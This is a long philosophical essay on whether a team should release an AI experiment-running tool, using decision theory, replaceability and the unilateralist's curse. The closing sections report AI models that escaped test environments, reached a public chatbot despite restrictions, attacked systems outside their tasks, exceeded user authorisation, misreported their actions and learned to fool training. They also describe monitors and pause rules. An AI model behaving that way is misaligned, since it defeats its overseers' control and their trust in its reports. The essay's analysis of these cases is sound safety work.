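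The Kelly rule is to bet the fraction of one's money that maximizes its long-run growth rate. For this bet the fraction is one half. A gambler who follows the rule and wins 15 of 20 tosses ends up with about $13,700, while the gambler who bet everything had nothing after her first loss.

Alexander thinks that science and technology are excellent bets, and that people have often done great damage by blocking them. He agrees that opponents of nuclear power helped to keep the world dependent on fossil fuels. Society recovered from leaded gasoline and from thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused birth defects, but it could not recover from a technology that destroyed the world. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, they will probably suffer some accidents and end up much richer. If each of the ten instead had an even chance of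 killing everybody, the probability of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024. Still, he doesn't rule out ever taking such a risk, and he would find a world that never built AI rather depressing.

One objection is that the Kelly rule isn't right for everybody. It maximises the average logarithm of a gambler's wealth, which is minus infinity if she has any chance of losing everything. On the usual theory of expected value, someone who values every extra dollar as much as the last should bet everything every time. People disagree partly about which of these gamblers we should imitate when humanity's future is at stake. The figure of 1 in 1,024 is the same either way, because it is the chance that all ten bets succeed.

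The bigger difficulty is applying the argument to the team, because the programmers aren't choosing how much of the world to stake. Other people are already making a bet on AI that, in our example, has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and keeping the experiment runner private wouldn't stop them. Releasing it would change the odds by an unknown amount. Alexander's argument is a good reason not to build a technology that could end the world, and to welcome agreements that keep others from building it. It gives the team a reason to withhold its tool only to the extent that the tool would worsen the odds, raise the stakes or make the bet happen sooner.

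### Being cautious on other people's behalf

Even if the team could show that its tool narrowed the range of outcomes, that wouldn't count in the tool's favour under standard expected value theory if the average value stayed the same. This assumes we have measured the value of each outcome correctly. The theory can justify disliking a wide range of *incomes*, because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but it gives no further reason to dislike a wide range of *value*.

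*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives an example that makes this look too strict. Sheila is a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species exactly as much as the last. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started, and she thinks each equally likely. The second has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the first hardly seems irrational.

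Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* permits this. We start with the worst outcome an option could have, then add each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on how likely the improvement is. In ordinary expected value, the weight is the probability. A cautious person might square it, so a 50% chance of improvement gets a weight of 25%. Sheila's risky trip then scores 0 + 0.25 × 100, or 25, which is below 49.

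If this theory is right, a narrower range can be worth having for its own sake. But the theory doesn't always favour preventing extinction. Pettigrew imagines that humanity could have a very long and happy future or an equally long and miserable one, in which a small oligarchy enslaves almost everybody. He assumes the happy future is 100 times as likely (1 in 100,000 against 1 in 10 million) and the misery would be as bad as the happiness would be good. On the standard theory, the happy future outweighs the miserable one, so preventing extinction is an excellent idea.

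Now suppose a moderately cautious person raises each probability to the power of 1.5 before using it as a weight. (A birdwatcher with roughly this attitude would accept 35 species for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or none.) The weight on the happy future drops to about 3 in 100 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to about 15 in 100 million, so misery counts for about five times as much as happiness. Preventing extinction raises the chances of both futures in the same proportion, so on this theory it does more harm than good, and an imaginary charity that worked towards a painless end for humanity would be the better choice.

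Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as proof that something is wrong with the assumptions, and he leaves open what. One could reject his way of adding up happiness over billions of years, for example, or deny that moral choices should use this kind of theory. Either way, anyone who defends the variance argument by appealing to risk aversion has to say which outcomes are the worst. If some futures are much worse than extinction, a tool that makes extinction less likely may increase variance by making those futures, which a cautious person fears most, more likely.

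Pettigrew also considers whose caution should decide. In another of his examples, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous slope. All of them value the summit and fear injury equally, but three would rather turn back and five would rather go on. The leader can't consult them, and if she falls, everyone falls with her. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm other people, the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Buchak had proposed a stricter rule, that when we don't know another person's attitude to risk, we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, since it would let one very cautious citizen in a million rule out a nuclear power station that nearly everyone else considers worth the danger.

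Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to extending this idea to future generations and denies that respect for their attitudes requires caution on their behalf. Other critics add that our choices affect which people will exist, so it is unclear whose attitudes we would be overriding. These objections give less support to releasing the experiment runner, because most of the people it might endanger soon are already alive. Many of them are cautious, so they would have reason to welcome the tool if it reduced variance, as insurance does, and to resist it if it increased variance, as a lottery ticket does, but the programmers can't tell them which effect it will have.

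### The world's risk and one's own

A team can be cautious about how the world turns out or about what it contributes, and the two attitudes can recommend opposite choices. In the best case for the defender, the tool changes a world worth 25 into one worth 34, or a world worth 100 into one worth 91. Anyone who dislikes risk in how the world turns out should want the tool. But the team's own contribution is a gamble between adding 9 and subtracting 9, while doing nothing would certainly contribute zero. A team that dislikes risk in its own contribution should therefore keep the tool private, even though releasing it would make the future safer in the defender's sense.

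Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that the second attitude can't come from pure benevolence, the wish that the world be as good as possible, but they think the attitude is common among donors. Some prefer to spread a small sum over several charities, or to fund malaria nets instead of work to prevent extinction, because they don't want to risk their money achieving nothing. Greaves said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that someone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid work on extinction, because any one person's contribution will almost certainly not change the outcome.

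One of their examples, adapted to the numbers above, shows the conflict with benevolence. Without a certain tool, the world will be worth 25 or 100, with equal odds. With the tool, the world that would have been worth 25 is worth 101, and the world that would have been worth 100 is worth 25. The tool therefore gives the world even odds of 25 or 101, which is plainly better than even odds of 25 or 100. But the toolmaker's own contribution is equally likely to be a gain of 76 or a loss of 75. If she dislikes risk in her own contribution even moderately, she won't build the tool, even though it would improve the world's prospects.

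The attitude can also be self-defeating when several people share it. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. A risky project does no harm and saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. The donors will save four lives in total whether both play safe or both take the risk, but if both play safe they also do the harm twice. Yet a donor who wants to be sure that he himself saves lives will play safe.

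Toolmakers could easily fall into this trap. Suppose one team owns the experiment runner from the earlier pair and another owns the proof tool. A team that is anxious enough about doing harm will hold its tool back. If both teams do, the chance of catastrophe stays at 10%, whereas releasing both tools would cut it to 9%. The teams could avoid this by talking to each other and judging the two tools as a single project.

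Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who care about their own record may want a meaningful life, and they doubt that such a record gives meaning to someone who set out to do good. But they don't claim that only benevolence matters morally, and there is a better reason for the programmers to care about their own contribution. If causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it, subtracting 9 from the world weighs more than adding 9 to it. The programmers would then have a reason other than vanity to keep their tool private, and that reason would hold even if the tool were proved to narrow the range of outcomes.

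## Does it matter that others would build the tool anyway?

Karpathy's script is only 630 lines long, so our programmers are probably not the only people who could release an experiment runner. If a rival would release the same software in six months, the programmers can say that their decision affects only those six months, which seems to excuse a release. But the more teams that could release a harmful tool, the more likely it is that one of them will mistake it for a good one, and this is a reason to hold back.

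### Six months of difference

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who works on chemical weapons because somebody else would take the job if he refused. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary of his paper for students, Glover accepted part of this excuse. He thought that if an act truly makes no difference, its consequences can't make it wrong.

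The philosopher Derek Parfit supports this way of counting with an example in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1984). Rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. He clearly should, because the other four will save the miners without him. If we credited him with a fifth of the rescue, or 20 lives, we would wrongly conclude that he should stay. We have to measure the good an act does by comparing what happens if someone does it with what would happen otherwise.

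The argument from *replaceability* relies on the same comparison. It holds that a builder's choice matters less if others would build the same thing. In an earlier example, a year's delay reduced the tool's effect by a quarter, so six months might reduce it by an eighth. If the programmers release the tool now, the chance of catastrophe is 8% or 12%. If they hold back and the rival releases it in six months, the chance is 8.25% or 11.75%. Their choice therefore changes the chance by a quarter of a percentage point, instead of the two points it would change if nobody else would build the tool.

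The possible benefit has shrunk as much as the possible harm. At a credence of 60% that the tool helps, releasing it now lowers the average danger by 0.05 points instead of 0.4, and at 40% it raises the average by 0.05 instead of 0.4. The same act still has the higher expected value, and programmers who didn't know which act that was still don't know. If releasing the tool was wrong, it is still wrong when a rival would build it anyway, though less serious. The rival also weakens the case for funding the tool as a contribution to safety, since the money now buys an eighth of the benefit.

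The fact that a rival would build the tool anyway can even be a reason to build something else. Parfit imagines a rescuer who can save either J's life or K's arm. Someone else will certainly save J if the rescuer doesn't, but nobody else can save K's arm, so Parfit thinks the rescuer should save the arm. Suppose the team could instead write its tests for deception, which nobody else would write and which would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Without a rival, the experiment runner would be the better project if the programmers were more than 62.5% confident that it helps, but with a rival, the tests are better even if the programmers are certain that the runner helps.

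The benefit and the harm of building the tool shrink equally only if the rival would build the same tool. The rival might include the dangerous component that coordinates thousands of chips, which our team would leave out. An early release could keep that component off the market if it persuaded the rival to give up, but if the rival went ahead anyway, the world would get the basic tool sooner and the dangerous component as well.

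The programmers therefore need evidence that a particular rival is working on a similar tool, will make it public, and won't change its plans because of theirs. A laboratory with a private experiment runner doesn't count, because outsiders can't use it. A vague sense that somebody will build the tool is weak evidence. If there is a 50% chance that a rival releases the tool in six months and a 50% chance that nobody ever does, the team's expected effect is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 2, or about 1.1 points, more than half of the original two points.

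### Do small advances stay small?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), an essay from the AI alignment company Conjecture, argues against justifying work on the grounds that others would do it anyway. Its example is Christiano's defence of his work on human feedback, which he thought other people would increasingly have done without him.

Conjecture first replies that people overestimate how soon others will have the same idea. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and commercial pressure was weak. Conjecture says that for a few years, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text-adventure game AI Dungeon knew that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. A critic commented on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that the technique spread when models became good enough to use it, and that people in the laboratories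 had often discussed it. Either way, Conjecture's reply is weaker for an experiment runner in 2026, since Karpathy has already published one.

Conjecture also argues that progress compounds, so a small advance today can have large effects later. One of its defenders gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows at 20% a year and becomes $12.4 billion after ten years. A commenter objected that under steady exponential growth a head start never gets longer. Both are right, as we can see by supposing that total investment without the discovery is $20 billion and also grows at 20% a year. The extra $2 billion puts the field a little over six months ahead of schedule. Ten years later the field has about $136 billion instead of $124 billion, but its lead is the same. The date when dangerous AI arrives is what matters for safety, and compounding alone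 moves it no further than the original advance did.

The lead does get longer if the release speeds up growth itself, for instance by attracting people and money that would otherwise have stayed away. Conjecture thinks step-by-step reasoning did this by making models more impressive. If a release raised the growth rate from 20% to 21%, the field would be about five and a half months ahead of where it would otherwise have been after ten years, and eleven months ahead after twenty. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts looked for such effects in data on AI and other technologies and reported that a large advance didn't seem to change the later rate of progress, though the data were few and the analysis was preliminary.

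But a rival's release would also attract newcomers. If that release came six months later and raised growth by the same amount, our team's release would add only six months of faster growth, putting the field about eight days ahead. So the effect on newcomers is a good reply to the objection that the tool is too minor to matter, but a much weaker one when the objector can show that the same tool is coming anyway.

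Another commenter thought that even a real acceleration does less harm than it seems to. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI closer by only half a year, because chips, investment and training new researchers also take time. People would lose a year now and get half a year back later, when the danger was clearer and safety research more useful. If a later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the loss and gain cancel out. The commenter still guessed that faster progress had become harmful on balance.

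### When everyone can say the same

Conjecture's remaining objection is that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused them. In Glover's best-known example of this kind of harm, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but the whole village goes hungry. Glover thought we should hold each bandit responsible for his share, which is a hundred beans, or one lunch. Similarly, if a hundred tools each bring dangerous AI a day closer, together they bring it more than three months closer. Each team is responsible for the day its tool contributed, however small that seems, but not for the whole three months.

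A commenter on Conjecture's essay tried to estimate how much safety researchers speed up capabilities in total. If they are 10% of the field and their work speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as working on capabilities directly would, together they speed up the field by about 1%. If losing a month to faster capabilities is ten times as bad as gaining a month of safety research is good, this side effect cancels a tenth of the value of the safety work. Assuming a tenth is reasonable for someone studying a narrow fault in a model. But a team that wanted to advance capabilities might build almost the same experiment runner as ours, and if we assume that safety work speeds up capabilities as much as direct work would, the side effect cancels the whole benefit.

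If others would build the tool anyway, each builder may truthfully say that the outcome would have been the same without him. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, so neither person makes a difference, given what the other does. In 1984 Parfit held that each acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together does harm. He later withdrew this. In *What We Together Do*, an unpublished draft, Parfit (1988) says that, judged by the actual consequences, the pair acts wrongly but neither person does. But someone deciding what to do has to go by what he can expect. If there is any chance that enough others will hold back, and he would lose nothing by doing so, he should hold back too.

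Suppose five teams have a tool that they all know will raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 12% if at least one of them releases it. If there is a 5% chance that the other four will all hold back, a team that holds back lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points on average, saving about eight million lives. Parfit warns against ignoring even much smaller chances, since nuclear engineers who ignored every one-in-a-million chance would soon cause a disaster. A reactor has many parts, and each could fail on any day.

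Here nobody knows that the tool is harmful, so withholding it may make things worse. Parfit's argument shows that we can't excuse releasing the tool by saying that others would have released it anyway, but it doesn't show that releasing it is wrong.

Glover rejected the question "what if everyone did that?" because it is unclear what "that" refers to. For example, if everybody released tools only when a rival was certain to release the same ones next week, little would change, but if everybody released them on a hunch that a rival would, AI could advance much faster. He also noticed that acts can start spirals, as when supporters leave a losing party, making it less worth supporting. A team that publicly holds its tool back might make it easier for the next team to do the same, in which case its choice matters more than the argument from replaceability suggests.

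### The most optimistic team decides

In the mid-nineteenth century many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but almost nobody had. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly thinking they "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such mistakes are likely even if everyone means well. When any one of several people can act alone, the person most optimistic about the idea decides for all of them. This *unilateralist's curse* resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

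Suppose a tool would raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, an effect of −1. Five teams estimate the effect independently. Their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and a team releases the tool if its estimate is above zero. Each team has a 16% chance of releasing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so at least one team releases the tool 58% of the time. If the teams average their estimates instead, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the average is above zero only 1.3% of the time.

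Averaging reduces the variance of the teams' judgement, not of outcomes, since the tool is exactly as harmful as before.

The table compares several ways of deciding. The good tool has an effect of +1, meaning that it lowers the danger by one point.

| Who decides | Bad tool released | Good tool blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five teams can release it | 58% | 0.01% |
| One team, chosen by lot | 16% | 16% |
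| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| Average of the five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Any one of five teams can veto it | 0.01% | 58% |

The last row shows the opposite danger. If release needs unanimous agreement, the most pessimistic team decides, and a good tool is as likely to be withheld as a bad one is to be released when any team can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and compare it to the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. People who worry about AI may prefer withholding a good tool to releasing a bad one. But if good and bad tools are equally common and equally powerful, requiring unanimity loses as much as letting any team act alone, and a vote or an average is far better than either.

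### Errors that teams share

These figures hold only if the teams make independent mistakes. AI researchers read the same papers, talk to the same people and mostly enjoy building things, so their mistakes will often coincide. Suppose half of the variance in each team's error comes from something they all share. The curse is then weaker, because the chance that at least one of the five wrongly approves the bad tool falls from 58% to 41%. But the remedy weakens more, because the average of the five teams' estimates is wrong 9.8% of the time instead of 1.3%. Even the average of a thousand teams' estimates would be wrong about 8% of the time.

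A shared bias is worse, because averaging doesn't remove it. If every team overestimates the tool by 1.5 points, a single team wrongly approves it 69% of the time, while five teams using their average estimate wrongly approve it 87% of the time. Adding more teams with the same bias raises that rate further.

Conjecture thinks AI researchers do lean this way, because they gain money and prestige by developing new capabilities. One commenter had seen the opposite among safety researchers, who feel uneasy about contributing to the danger and face social pressure not to. Our programmers probably feel both pressures, so they would learn more from a sceptic in another field than from a fifth team like themselves.

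### Sharing estimates, deferring and taking turns

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position reduce their chance of acting alone by enough to remove the unilateralist's curse. The obvious way is to share evidence and reasoning, which also helps teams notice when two estimates are based on the same interviews. But a team may not know who else has a similar tool, and describing its own could give a careless rival the idea. Teams may also still disagree after sharing everything.

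If the teams can't talk, each can demand a higher estimate before it acts, as a sensible bidder lowers her bid. In a model where good and bad tools are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two teams should release the tool only if it estimates the effect to be at least 0.54, and each of four teams only if its estimate is at least 1. With four teams, this higher bar reduces the chance that somebody releases a tool with an effect of −1 from 50% to about 9%, and the chance that none of them releases a tool with an effect of +1 is only 6%. To calculate the bar, a team needs to guess the number of teams and have a probability distribution over how good such tools tend to be. Our programmers have no such distribution, so they can't work out how much higher to set the bar, although they can still notice that they are unusually optimistic.

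Another remedy is to let somebody else decide while keeping one's own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule that only the tallest person able to act may do so, and only if he thinks it is a good idea. Taking turns or drawing lots would work the same way. This removes the curse because the decision no longer goes to the most optimistic team. But it also ignores what the other four teams know, which is why the table shows it doing worse than a vote. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people would accept such a rule.

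Deferring to a recognised process is more realistic. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines the following February. Teams that can't arrange a vote can each imagine one and release the tool only if they think most of the other teams would approve. This helps even if people overestimate how many others agree with them, provided the most enthusiastic teams realise they are unusual.

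Who votes also matters. People who thought experiment runners were too dangerous may never have built one, so a vote among teams that have one leaves out the sceptics. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) add that the principle could strengthen groups that are already powerful by helping them coordinate. If the large laboratories voted on which tools the public may have, they might keep the tools for themselves. Including people who would bear the risk would reduce both problems, although they may know less about the software.

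One objection to this deference is that much of what we now count as progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. If Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, he would probably not have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that earlier generations may have deferred too much for other reasons, in which case the unilateralist's curse would have partly offset that excess.

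Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks the curse is real but that institutions often deal with it. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. An economy likewise needs entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people think are worthless. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three descriptions. Once our programmers publish their code, people can use it without any further testing, so the programmers can't rely on later checks as the chemist can.

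### Both at once

The five-team model also shows how replaceability and the curse interact. If our programmers hold back the tool with an effect of −1, there is still a 50% chance that at least one of the other four teams will release it. Holding back therefore prevents the harm only half the time, so the programmers can fairly count the expected effect of releasing it themselves as −0.5 instead of −1.

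The five teams can't treat the tool's release as inevitable. In 42% of cases, all five correctly judge that the tool is harmful, and if each acts on that judgement, nobody releases it. But if each team assumes that another will release it anyway and sees no point in abstaining alone, all five may release a tool they all think is harmful.

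## When should evidence of net harm reverse the verdict?

Suppose a team decides that releasing an experiment runner is permissible, then finds evidence that the tool does harm. How much evidence should reverse the decision depends on why the team thought the release was permissible.

### One finding and two teams

A finding counts against the tool if it is more likely when the tool is harmful than when it is beneficial. If it is twice as likely, its *likelihood ratio* is 2. To update our credence that the tool is harmful, we convert it to odds, multiply by the ratio and convert the result back to a probability.

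If a team thinks the tool is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, its odds of harm are 1 to 1. A finding that is twice as likely if the tool is harmful as it would be if the tool were beneficial raises those odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% probability. If release would make the chance of catastrophe 12% with a harmful tool and 8% with a beneficial one, the average rises from 10% to about 10.7%, and release is no longer permissible by expected value. A much weaker finding would have been enough, because releasing and withholding the tool had exactly the same expected value before.

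A second team knows less than our programmers and thinks any credence in harm from 20% to 80% is reasonable, which means odds from 1:4 to 4:1. The same finding doubles the odds at both ends, so the credences now range from 33% to 89%, and the average chance of catastrophe after release ranges from 9.3% to 11.6%. Release is still better on some of these credences and worse on others, so maximality still permits both acts. It forbids release only if the evidence raises the lowest credence in harm above 50%, which requires a likelihood ratio above 4.

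Under maximality, a team that knows less keeps its permission against stronger evidence of harm. Our programmers, whose credences run from 40% to 60%, lose theirs at any ratio above 1.5. If their credences ran from 10% to 90%, they would lose it only at a ratio above 9. A team that thought every credence from 0% to 100% was reasonable could never lose its permission, because no finding can change a credence of 0%.

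The table shows the likelihood ratio above which each team may no longer release the tool. These thresholds change if the possible harm and the possible benefit differ in size.

| Chance of catastrophe after release | Even credence, expected value | Credences from 20% to 80%, maximality |
|---|---|---|
| 8% or 12% | Above 1 | Above 4 |
| 8% or 14% | Already forbidden | Above 2 |
| 6% or 12% | Above 2 | Above 8 |

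Giving extra weight to the harm one causes has a similar effect. If harm caused counts three times as much as harm prevented, the second team is no longer permitted to proceed at a ratio of just over 1.3.

### Why a small finding may settle nothing

The second team's attitude resembles one that philosophers have studied in choices between very different goods. Suppose a woman has no preference between a ski trip and a beach holiday. If she thought them exactly equal in value, adding a dollar to the ski trip would make her choose it. But she may still have no preference between the ski trip with the dollar and the beach holiday, even though she prefers the ski trip with the dollar to the ski trip alone. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes this attitude as insensitive to "mild sweetening" and adds that it can feel like tortured ambivalence.

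The team is unsure what to believe rather than what it wants, but the effect is the same as in her case. Fixing a minor fault in the tool makes release slightly better on every credence, but not better than keeping the tool private. Similarly, a weak finding of harm makes release slightly worse without settling the choice.

Small differences can still matter in other choices. *Hard Choices Made Harder* discusses a puzzle of Hare's in which a woman chooses between two closed boxes. A fair coin decides which box holds a ski voucher and which holds a beach voucher, and someone then adds a dollar to one of them. If she could see inside, she would have no preference between the boxes, whichever way the coin landed. But she can't see inside, and each box gives her the same even chance of either trip, so Hare advises taking the one with the dollar.

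Maximality has similar implications for tools. Suppose the team has two experiment runners that are equally good on every reasonable credence. A weak finding against one makes the other better on every such credence, so it is impermissible for the team to release the first if it could release the second instead. But the finding doesn't give the team a decisive reason to keep both private.

### Whether the permission should last so long

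A defender of maximality can say that a lasting permission to release the tool follows from admitting ignorance. The permission to keep the tool private lasts just as long, since maximality would require release only if the favourable evidence were more than four times as likely if the tool is beneficial as if it is harmful.

But the team has to combine the findings as they come in. If it compares each new finding with its original range, it can dismiss every one because none has a likelihood ratio above 4. Three independent findings with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 8, which raises even the lowest credence in harm from 20% to 67%, so the permission should end with the third.

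A more serious objection is that higher stakes may make the permission harder to overturn, when most people would expect them to make it easier. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, proposes that a person's preferences are indeterminate when her confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. A team might be confident enough in a range of 40% to 60% to use it for a tool that could only waste people's time, but insist on 20% to 80% when human extinction is possible. Under maximality, the likelihood ratio needed to forbid release then rises from 1.5 to 4.

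Hill's theory doesn't require maximality, and it suggests two strategies for choosing when preferences are indeterminate. A defender could also keep maximality but be stricter about which credences are reasonable. The team would then include the 20% only if somebody who has studied the tool could defend it, not merely because nobody has refuted it. This would stop a lazy team from gaining a lasting permission, but a careful team that is still very uncertain would keep one. Because publishing code is so hard to undo, that is a good reason to doubt that maximality should be the only rule.

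### Which evidence tells the two cases apart

A team can also use the likelihood ratio to judge which evidence is worth collecting. The next table uses invented chances to illustrate how to grade some findings that a team might make in its tool's first year. The last two columns show how each finding would change a credence in harm of 50% and one of 20%, the lowest that the second team considers reasonable.

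| Finding | Chance if harmful | Chance if beneficial | Ratio | 50% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities laboratories are among the heaviest users | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| A capabilities advance cites the tool | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| The tool is involved in a serious incident | 10% | 4% | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| In a controlled comparison, it speeds up capabilities far more than safety | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% | 43% |
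| Capabilities researchers adopt it and safety researchers hardly do | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% | 60% |

Any one of these findings would make release wrong for a team whose credence is evenly split, but only the last would make it wrong for the second team.

Adoption by capabilities laboratories is weak evidence of net harm, because they employ most of the field's researchers and would probably use any good experiment runner, including one that made a catastrophe less likely. It is much more worrying if safety researchers don't use the tool, since most of its expected benefit depends on them. If nobody uses it, the team has learned mainly that its effect is small.

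A citation doesn't show that the advance depended on the tool, as we saw with the Hyena architecture. Laboratories that keep their results private cite nothing, so a harmful tool might have few citations. The team would learn more by asking users what they would have done without the tool.

A controlled comparison is better because the team can do it before release. It can give the runner the same budget to improve a safety score and a capabilities score, then check whether the methods it finds for safety also make models better at unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes an experiment that shows how changing one thing at a time can isolate a cause better than reading records of past incidents. The company suspected that training tasks which reward cheating had contributed to its models' misbehaviour, so it trained a model on 80 tasks that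 were open to cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

Even a careful comparison can mislead if it covers too few kinds of behaviour. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, with tempting targets outside the assigned task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, while the newer Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. Either result alone would have given the wrong idea of how much safer Astra was.

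Incidents are better evidence of immediate damage than of net effect, because an incident can also expose a fault in time for people to fix it, as we saw with the cybersecurity tests. A year without incidents is even weaker evidence. With the figures in the table, it lowers the probability of net harm only from 50% to about 48%, because most harmful tools would also get through their first year without an incident.

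The team can multiply ratios only if the findings are independent. If safety researchers avoid the tool because they have read that it doesn't help them, the last two findings in the table overlap, and multiplying 3 by 6 counts part of the evidence twice. The team may also be unsure of a finding's ratio. If it can say only that the ratio is between 1 and 4, the range of its credences in harm widens from 20–80% to 20–94%. Maximality still permits release in that case, even though the finding is worrying.

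### Judging one's own tool

People who have spent a year building a tool usually want to conclude that it is harmless. They can do so without ignoring evidence, because the link between research and catastrophe is vague enough to allow an innocent explanation for almost any finding.

Suppose the second team sees five independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their combined ratio is 32, which raises the team's lowest credence in harm from 20% to 89%. But the team could explain away part of each finding and treat its ratio as 1.2 without any single judgement looking outrageous. The combined ratio would then be only about 2.5, the lowest credence would rise to 38%, and the team would conclude that it may still release the tool.

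Anthropic had a similar problem with its training tasks. Its automated monitors flagged flawed tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Our team could take a similar precaution by asking people with no stake in the tool to estimate the ratios.

The year of work can also bias the team through the *sunk cost fallacy*, which is continuing with a project because of what one has already spent on it. The programmers can't recover that year whether they release the tool or not. They could ask whether they would release it if a stranger had just handed them the finished code and all the evidence against it. Anthropic had much less to give up in February 2026, when it threw away three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview and resumed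 from an earlier copy after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool the training process.

If safety researchers have come to depend on the tool, they will lose future work when the team stops maintaining it. The team should count that loss, because it is not a sunk cost. It should also count, as a benefit, the future work lost by users who make AI more dangerous.

### Deciding in advance what would count

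The team can protect itself from some of this bias by writing down, before it sees the evidence, which findings would make it stop. At that point it doesn't know which result it will want to explain away. If it publishes the list, other people can also check whether it stops when it said it would.

The controlled comparison in the table shows how much a trigger can reduce the risk. Suppose a team thinks its tool is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial, and promises to keep it private if the comparison goes badly. A bad result has a 60% chance if the tool is harmful and a 20% chance if it is beneficial. The average chance of catastrophe is then 9.6%, compared with 10% if the team releases the tool regardless. If the team finds an excuse to ignore half of the bad results, the average is 9.8%, so it loses half the benefit of running the test.

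A trigger also needs a default for unclear results. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced such a rule for training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Under the rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), if monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This default is reasonable because a needless pause does much less harm than a real breach. If a breach would do a hundred times as much harm, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1%.

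Writing the rule down didn't guarantee a quick response. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. If the alert belonged to the most serious category, OpenAI took far longer than its own rule allowed.

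### What AI developers did in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this was required by the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's 2023 policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it confirmed, on 1 September, that Astra had reached the critical level.

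The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. After the September escape, it again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, after using AI agents to attack its defences and fixing the flaws they found.

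In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did better than its predecessor in some respects, but it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI had already paid to train the model, so this is a better example of resisting sunk costs than three lost days.

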